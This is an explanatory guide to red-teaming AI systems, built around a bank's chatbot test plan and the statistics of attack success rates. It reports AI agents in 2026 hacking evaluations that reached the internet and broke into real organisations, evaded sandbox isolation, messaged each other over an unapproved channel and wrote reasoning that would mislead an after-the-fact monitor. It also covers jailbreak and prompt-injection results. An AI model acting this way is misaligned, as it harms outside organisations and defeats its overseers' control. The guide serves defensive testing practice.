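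The bank isolates the test copy by blocking its access to the live systems and the internet, except for one connection to the rented model. Before each day's testing, someone tries to get past the block, because an internet connection may exist even if the network diagram doesn't show one.

Stop conditions define when testers should halt without waiting for a meeting. They should stop if they see a real customer's data, reach a system that isn't on the list or notice that the live service has slowed. If an agent does the testing, a separate program that the agent can't alter should end the run as soon as the agent tries to contact an unlisted address. The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't complete its task.

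The logging clause requires a record of each prompt, reply, software version and network connection, with the time and the tester's name. The bank stores these records where neither the testers nor their agents can change them. A person or a program also has to check the records during the test, while there is still time to stop anything that goes wrong.

The rules name four emergency contacts, two at the bank, one at the testing company and one at the developer, and give phone numbers that work at night. At least one of these contacts must have the power to stop the test without the product team's agreement. The rules also make another person responsible for notifying any outside organisation the test has affected, and set a deadline for doing so.

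The last clause covers dangerous or illegal material. If a tester gets the chatbot to produce instructions that could help someone cause serious injury, the tester records that it happened, puts the text in encrypted storage and leaves it out of the main report. If real customer data appears, the tester notes the kind of data but doesn't copy it.

Some material is illegal even to possess. In many countries, keeping sexual images of children is a crime with very few exceptions, and a contract with the bank doesn't exempt testers. Testers should not try to produce such material. If it appears anyway, they should stop, make no copies and call the bank's lawyer, who finds out what the law requires them to report or preserve.

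### Tests that reached real organisations

The 2026 incidents happened in tests of how well AI models can hack. In this kind of test, the model plays the attacker, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with invented targets. Developers reduce the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do, so containment matters even more than in a test of a bank's chatbot.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported its own breach. The incidents involved six runs, all in or connected with environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. In the most serious incident, Claude accessed a database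 containing several hundred rows of real data.

Network isolation failed first, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open without either knowing. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. There was also no clause on permitted targets, and the prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information it had to retrieve. The runs had no real-time monitoring, which could have caught the mistake sooner. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, that its first review had missed.

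Anthropic moved faster once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. A clause setting a notification deadline might have led Anthropic to tell them before the weekend.

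Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had given an invented company a name that matched a real internet domain. Irregular writes that the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic states that none of the prompts defined which systems were in scope. Both accounts could be true, because instructions can include a target's address without forbidding attacks on other systems.

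Irregular also reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, even a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Checking directly whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much more reliable.

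Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with the same evaluator, Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular likewise traces the later disclosures to one underlying issue, which suggests that when several developers rely on one evaluator, a single wrong setting can affect them all. The disclosures are therefore not independent evidence that isolation often fails.

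### New terms for evaluators

Irregular disabled the evaluation and began expanding its manual review of what models do during tests. It also wants to recheck invented names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain at any time.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them on new terms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before each evaluation. Before a run, the organisation should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision. It should also check that the task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way to do it. During the run, a monitor must end the exercise if the model goes outside the scope of the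 test.

The new terms also require evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions in each prompt. If the model must not use the internet, evaluators have to tell it so, rather than claim that it has no internet access. In the earlier tests, that false claim may have made it easier for Claude to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Better prompts will probably help, but they won't be enough, because an evaluator can't rely on a model to stay within a written limit. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models also tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and would take harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much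 less often. But in a simulated version of another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These were simulations, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

A monitor can also make mistakes if it relies on the model's account of its own actions. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a run afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Evaluators should therefore also base their stop conditions on which systems the model contacts.

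Isolation is not always possible. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. In such a test, testers have to rely on the list of permitted targets and the live monitor, rather than isolation, to keep the model within scope. Anthropic now works with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its declared scope.

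### The Hugging Face breach

In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the models broke through the isolation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They also passed messages to one another through a channel that OpenAI had not approved.

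OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message channel and also found cases of forbidden internet access. When a service failed in early July, the leaders of the security response did not know about the channel or understand its significance. Their staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access, and within days they broke into Hugging Face.

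Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Isolation failed, but the tests also lacked a clear stop condition. With one, the May observation would have halted the tests, and the team that made it would have known whom to call. The agents also had no good way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel during the breach.

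OpenAI has since locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and started building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It is also using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise incident response, which could help a warning like the one in May reach the people who can stop a test.

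On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Under them, before restarting after an incident, an organisation should confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown controls work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also document the decision and the risk it has accepted. The agencies want organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.

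The bank can add the restart rule to its own stop conditions. If a tester reaches a real account, the test stops until the bank has blocked the route, the tester has retried the same steps without success, and the head of security has signed a new authorisation.

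## Choosing testers and running the exercise

The scope for the bank's chatbot allows 240 hours of testing but doesn't specify what kind of tester to use. The bank could use its own staff, invite specialists in fraud or debt, recruit ordinary customers, or run a program that writes and sends the prompts. These options have different strengths, so a good exercise usually needs more than one.

| Testers | What they find | What they cost | What they tend to miss |
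|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Faults in how the parts fit together, because they know the system | Permanent salaries, but little preparation for each test | Problems their colleagues also overlooked |
| Invited subject experts | Errors only a specialist would recognise, such as harmful advice about debt | Fees, contracts and time to explain the system | Weaknesses outside their subject |
| Ordinary users | Misunderstandings, unexpected requests, problems of language or culture | Recruitment, payment, supervision and many weak reports to sort | Attacks that take technical skill or long preparation |
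| Automated attackers | Rare failures and many variants of a known weakness | Engineering, computing and staff time to check results | New kinds of harm, and failures the scoring program can't recognise |

Knowing the system well can also be a handicap. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that people who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

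Experts can misjudge users too. Psychologists who advised on an AI therapy product in the same study suggested standard questionnaires, which confused or annoyed people when a chatbot sent them. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend public testers for failures of this sort, since they may use a system in ways experts don't anticipate. (A later section covers mass public competitions.)

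### Microsoft's account

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who are members of the team, describe how it works in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The paper is therefore the company's own account, and it can't show how many weaknesses the team missed.

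Their threat-model scheme has five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The methods include the broad stages of an attack, the technique used at each stage and the exact steps needed to repeat it. The actor may be a criminal or someone who means no harm.

For the bank, the system is the chatbot with its link to the account database, and the actor is a fraudster with an ordinary account. The weakness might be that the account software relies on the chatbot to identify the customer. The impact would be that a stranger sees someone's balance. Microsoft's testers start with the impact and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because this makes their findings more likely to matter in practice. The testers identify risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

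Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons:

1. **Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.** A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction.
2. **Simple attacks often work.** Some researchers use a model's internal workings to calculate an input that will defeat it. This takes a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, so real attackers tend to use cheaper methods.
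3. **Red teaming is different from safety benchmarking.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for harms that someone has already defined, while a red team can find new ones.
4. **Automation helps testers cover more risks.** Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores replies.
5. **People are still essential.** They bring specialist knowledge, familiarity with other cultures and a sense of how a reply would affect the reader.
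6. **Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure.** Testers may not know how often a bad reply will recur or why it happened, and they may disagree about whether it was harmful.
7. **Language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones.** The outdated video component described earlier is an example of an existing risk.
8. **The work is never complete.** Testers and engineers can repeat rounds of attack and repair until an attack costs more than it would gain.

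Two of the team's five published cases involve users with no hostile intent. In one, testers posed as people in distress when talking to a chatbot, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who intended to harm themselves. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. The bank could use similar guidelines for customers who are desperate about their debts.

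In the other case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. It wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their gender, sent each one 50 times and labelled the images by hand. Repeating each prompt was sound design, but the published case includes four sample images but no counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company organises this work. Like Microsoft's account, it is a company's description of its own work.

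OpenAI's staff first choose the areas to test, based on early results, past policy problems and the ways they expect people to use the model. For each area, they write down what might go wrong, who might cause it and who might be harmed. They prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for the language model GPT-4, but focused more on misleading images and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The staff then look for testers with relevant expertise and a mix of backgrounds, languages and locations. Testers can suggest other areas once they start work.

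Which version of a model testers receive depends on the purpose of the test. They can use an early model without safeguards to discover its capabilities, but their findings may be out of date by the time of release. Testing the finished product shows them what customers will see, but if it is already on sale, customers may find a problem first. OpenAI also uses intermediate versions with some or all of the safeguards in place.

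Each tester normally records the conversation, the type of problem, its severity and the reason for that rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test to detect when the model strays from the approved voices.

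OpenAI also turns findings into evaluations that it can easily repeat. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs, so a few human discoveries could support a much larger test. DALL-E 3 uses a language model to prepare requests for the image generator, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused or adequately rewrote the unsafe ones. But because GPT-4 both wrote the extra prompts and judged the results, a blind spot in GPT-4 could affect both steps.

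Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is expensive and that its results go out of date as models change. Outside testers may also gain a commercial or research advantage from early access. As models become more capable, fewer people will be able to judge whether a specialised answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds for acceptable risk, which would leave developers less free to decide that their own results are good enough.

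### How automated testing works

A person gives an automated attacker a goal, such as getting the chatbot to promise a fee waiver. The attacker generates a batch of inputs, often with the help of another language model, sends them to the chatbot and saves the replies. A scoring program, often also a language model, rates each reply against the bank's policy. The attacker then varies the most promising inputs and repeats the process until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

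*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats automated red teaming as a search with a limited number of queries and adds requirements for variety and coverage. Without these requirements, a program may keep using one family of prompts that works. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that more recent attack programs can also plan and have memory.

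The scores determine what the attacking program tries next, so scoring errors misdirect the search as well as distort the final count. If the scorer mistakes a harmless reply for a failure, the program wastes attempts on variations of that input. If the scorer misses a real failure, the program may abandon a useful approach.

Even a fairly accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. The framework in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* detects failures with 89% accuracy. Suppose the bank's scorer is right 89% of the time about both good and bad replies, and 100 of 10,000 replies are bad. It will flag 89 of the bad replies and 1,089 good ones. About one in thirteen flagged replies will be a real failure, and the scorer will miss 11 failures.

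A raw count of findings can mislead. In an automated search described in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one attacking agent reported 26 findings, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler agents working together reported seven findings, of which three were real attacks, covering two types. These numbers are too small to show which design is better.

People therefore need to check the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, and choose scorers that suit the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team uses specialists. At the bank, a program can easily detect another customer's account number in a reply, but a debt adviser would be better at judging whether a suggestion about missed payments could hurt someone.

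### People and programs compared

Few large studies directly compare automated and manual red teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which argues for more automation, relies on a 2025 study of 1,674 people who made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models. In that study, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The paper also cites a set of 70 challenges in which the best models solved up to 61% and were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on difficult tasks.

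These results are good evidence that programs can solve set problems quickly, but weaker evidence that they can find harms nobody has listed, because every challenge comes with a goal. If participants chose their own methods, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate, which would make automation look more effective than it was.

Raising the success rate may also reduce the variety of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model against a defending one in three runs and tested it on 26 harmful behaviours. With training, the attacker succeeded more often but its attacks became less varied. The experiment was small, and Tava decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, so the stated margins of error are only nominal. Even so, the result gives the bank a reason to track how many kinds of failure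 its program finds, as well as the total number of failures.

Programs are better at running many tests, trying many variants and repeating a test whenever the model changes. People still seem better at deciding which harms matter, noticing unfamiliar ones and judging a reply in context. *Comparison requires valid measurement* also considers manual testing critical for finding new kinds of attack. But the case for using human testers is based more on practitioners' experience than on measurement, and it could weaken as automated attackers improve.

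Automated tests also depend on instructions that people write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with testing periods from thirty minutes to two weeks. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to one attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models or copies of itself.

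Instructions that included examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm led to successful attacks less often than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make a model more likely to refuse. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of the effect. Human testers may also respond differently.

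The bank still needs its definitions, but it could give the attacking program several versions of the instructions and save each one with its results. If the bank tried only one version, a low failure rate might reflect the wording of the instructions as much as the chatbot's safety.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Good testers achieve little if their employer ignores them. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in or close to red teaming in China for *Organization Matters*, including in-house testers, contractors, engineers and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers recruited the interviewees through social networks and referrals, so the interviews can show how organisations undermine testing but not how often this happens.

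Late testing was a common problem. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described tests just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage may be expensive and delay the launch.

One contractor's team tested weather-forecasting software and managed to generate false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make entertaining social media promotions. Then the testers showed that they could reach the system behind the forecasts and pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design, and the managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. In another test, a manager hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win.

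Red teams were also usually smaller and more junior than the teams defending the systems. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such testers may find it hard to insist on an unwelcome result. Smaller companies had less computing power to spare for safety tests because they were using it to catch up with competitors.

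Some organisations tested only what a regulator was likely to check. One interviewee worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get a chatbot to reproduce them. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators would probably notice only the worst company. Even flawless red teaming could change very little at such a company.

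Ren and colleagues recommend involving testers throughout development and doing more research with users. They didn't test these recommendations, but involving testers from the start makes sense because changes are easier to make early on. Under the bank's scope, the head of risk already receives the full report. Before the test begins, the bank can also reserve engineers' time for repairs.

### Protecting the testers

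Many testers have to read or look at disturbing material, and some have to help create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red teaming from content moderation, in which workers review what other people have posted. Red teamers may spend hours playing a violent racist or an abuser, and then have to document the model's replies. Testers have reported guilt, nightmares, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

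Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect testers from this harm. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving what looked like electric shocks to a virtual learner, even though they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. Testers in an Anthropic study, however, felt positively about their work. Some testers do suffer serious harm, but the evidence doesn't establish how many.

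The burden can also be unequal. *Organization Matters* describes one team in which men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

Automation can reduce testers' exposure to disturbing content, but someone still has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues used a program to run their attacks, but they still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

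Protection for testers should start with recruitment. Schwartz and colleagues want psychological safeguards in place before anyone enrols, and OpenAI recommends informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support. Testers should know what they may see and be able to refuse a topic without losing work. Microsoft's team also stresses that they need to be able to step away during an exercise.

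Pendse and colleagues suggest other measures from professions with similar demands. Actors use "de-roling", a routine for separating themselves from a character, and discuss the experience with colleagues afterwards. Testers could do the same, and use a separate computer profile for hostile role-play. Managers could vary assignments, as some do for social workers. Like war photographers, testers could also limit their exposure and learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly. Confidentiality agreements should leave testers free to talk about how the work affects them. Because these measures are adapted from other kinds of work, the bank should ask its testers whether they help.

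### A two-week schedule for the bank

The following illustrative schedule uses five testers instead of the two in the original scope: two members of the bank's security team, a fraud investigator, a debt adviser and an engineer who runs the automated attacker. If each tests for six hours a day over eight days, they complete the planned 240 hours in two weeks instead of three. The rest of each day is for notes, breaks and a short debriefing.

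The exercise starts eight weeks before launch to leave time for fixes. The rules of engagement, including the daily isolation check, apply throughout. The automated attacker runs only while someone is watching it.

| Day | Work | Testing hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | Explain the policy, the rules and the material testers may see. Let testers decline topics. Check the written permissions, fixed model version, invented accounts, logs and emergency contacts. Practise stopping the test. | None |
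| 2, Tuesday | Try by hand to see or change another invented customer's account. | 30 on account data |
| 3, Wednesday | Run automated variations of Tuesday's most promising attempts. Check every flagged reply and a random sample of the others. | 30 on account data |
| 4, Thursday | Run the 300 scripted conversations about fees. Invite ten customers, some of whom write in a second language, to ask about fees in their own words. | 30 on false promises |
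| 5, Friday | Read all 300 conversations, which takes about 15 hours at three minutes each, and repeat any doubtful ones. Explore problems the plan left out. Give the head of risk an interim report. | 20 on false promises, 10 open |
| 6, Monday | Adjust the plan to the first week's results. The fraud investigator leads slower attempts on account data, spread over several conversations. | 30 on account data |
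| 7, Tuesday | The debt adviser leads tests for investment advice. Testers play honest customers first, then customers who keep pressing for a recommendation. | 30 on investment advice |
| 8, Wednesday | Exchange findings. Each tester tries to reproduce a colleague's failures from the written record alone. | 10 on each of the three harms |
| 9, Thursday | Test whatever still worries the team, including replies to customers in distress about debt. Work in short shifts and rotate the role-play. | 30 open |
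| 10, Friday | Rank the failures, name a person to fix each one and list what nobody tested. The head of risk decides whether to delay the launch. Book the retest and hold a final debriefing, with a counsellor available. | None |

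## Turning a failed response into evidence of a flaw

Suppose a bank's testers get its chatbot to promise to waive an overdraft fee that the bank always charges. The reply proves that the chatbot can invent a waiver, but it doesn't show how often that happens or why. The wording of one request may have caused the error, or the chatbot may misread part of the price list, and the product team would fix those problems in different ways.

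For the worst failures, one instance can be enough evidence of a flaw. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". Under the bank's scope, one view of another customer's data is likewise enough to delay the launch. The testers still have to check the account software's log to confirm that the balance came from another customer's record, because the chatbot could have made it up.

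*GreyZone* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, recommends combining an explicit success criterion with a full record of what the agent did. In one of its cases, an agent's replies helped an attacking program refine its request for a secret credential, but the agent never revealed the credential. A tester who read only the cooperative replies might have reported the attack as a success.

### Single instances and systematic flaws

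To find out how often the chatbot invents the waiver, a tester repeats the question in fresh conversations. The original failure doesn't count towards the rate, because it is the reason the tester chose that question. If 200 questions each have a 0.5% chance of producing a failure, a tester who asks each one once will see one failure on average, and the question that produced it is no worse than the other 199.

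Repeating a prompt a few times is rarely enough to establish how often a model fails. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, depending on the model, 5–12% of prompts were refused in some runs and complied with in others, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. At a setting of 1.0, the range was 12–24%. Some of this variation came from the program that scored the replies rather than from the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores after three replies per prompt could have quite different failure rates when each prompt was repeated many more times.

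The tester also changes the wording, the type of account and the fee, because repeating one question won't show how far a fault extends. The flaw is narrow if the chatbot fails only on the original sentence. If it fails on many questions about joint accounts but none about single accounts, the flaw is systematic, and the product team has a good idea where to look. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise set a similar standard. According to CSET, participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

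A sound record of the waiver flaw might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim violated | The bank's policy: "The chatbot never offers a waiver that is not in the price list." |
| Configuration | Model version, standing instructions, randomness setting, guard model on, price list of 1 March, customer logged in with a joint account. |
| Trials | 60 new conversations, each with different wording. The chatbot invented a waiver in 9 and answered correctly in 51. All 60 transcripts attached. |
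| Scoring rule | A reply fails if an ordinary customer would take it as a promise. Two testers scored each reply separately, and the debt adviser settled two disagreements. |
| Estimated rate | 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 27%. |
| Comparison | The same 60 questions from a customer with a single account produced no invented waivers. |

The 51 correct replies belong in the record because readers can't calculate a failure rate from the nine failures alone. So does the configuration, because a small change to it can greatly alter the same model's results. VentureBeat reported that one type of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Extra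 safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Testers also have to record what counts as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses scored that way. Readers can estimate the share of similar prompts that can produce such a response (between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that would harm a user.

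### What a run of good replies allows

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
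| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. These are upper limits, so after 20 good replies the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in eight. A tester who writes "no failures found" without the number of trials hides that possibility.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The bank's 300 scripted conversations could therefore all go perfectly even though a patient fraudster has a better than even chance of succeeding. Limiting attempts per account would help, as long as the fraudster can't open more accounts.

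These formulas assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that no result affects another. The first assumption is often false for attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had been independent with a constant 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

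*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar pattern. CAISI staff tried five hijacking tasks on an AI agent 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance on each attempt, all five would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some attacks probably work often and others hardly ever, so repeating the weak ones achieves little. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

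For the bank, clustering of this kind makes a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose its engineer generated the 300 conversations by writing ten variations of each of 30 templates. If the chatbot handles one variation well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the conversations provide less information than 300 independent ones would. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 conversations are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and prefers a model that includes the correlation directly.

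Kaur also warns against counting the steps of an adaptive attack as separate trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. To get a second, the bank needs another tester who starts from the beginning without seeing the first tester's notes.

### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

The success rate of attacks on a model depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a test of prompt injection (hidden instructions) that Anthropic published in July 2026, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If a salesperson quotes a 3% success rate for one model and 20% for another, the difference could come entirely from the number of attempts allowed.

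Results also depend on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.56% of its attempts but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers mostly from Microsoft, argues that such mismatches undermine many published comparisons. It examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. For each harmful request, the study generated 392 replies with its own method and chose the most promising, but judged the established method on a single reply. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

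The Microsoft researchers sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak. When they collected 50 replies to each request at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeated attempts may explain much of the success credited to jailbreak methods.

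The prompts used to test a model may not all be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Researchers checked the set's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would still have a 100% "attack success rate" in that category.

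Scoring errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If a scorer catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, the rate it reports will on average be

*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true success rate. Take two systems with a true rate of 50%. If the scorer has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the first system's replies, it will report 60%. If it has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second system's, it will report 46%. The scorer is 80% accurate on both, so its overall accuracy gives no warning of the problem. This could happen if, for example, one system writes longer replies or refuses in an unusual style.

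In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 replies from two models under one type of attack. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the scorer.

One scorer found the first model more vulnerable and another found the second more vulnerable, but a human reader found little difference between the models. The first scorer had missed many replies that contained fake news or fake reviews. The second had flagged 34 replies from one model that the human considered harmless. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. With a scorer that graded harm from 1 to 5, changing only the pass mark lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

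A single researcher supplied the human labels, so they are a useful reference but may be wrong. Wan and colleagues also found that all eight scorers agreed on a much larger difference, between a weak type of attack and a strong one. An imperfect scorer can still detect large differences, but gaps of a few percentage points deserve suspicion.

Comparisons between companies have further problems. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. It also cautions that its results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because the attackers who supplied the test material had practised on that model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own figure of 3.77% for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't confirm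 Anthropic's similar figure of 3.1%, because the companies used different attacks and environments. Neither figure is the probability of a real breach.

To compare two models, the bank should test both itself, using the same prompts, safeguards and number of attempts. People should also check a sample of the scorer's decisions for each model.

### Estimating what the testers missed

The bank will also want to know how many flaws remain. If two teams have searched the same version of the chatbot separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate. Say the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any other flaw, its 30 findings are 30% of the total, so the total is

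40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 unseen.

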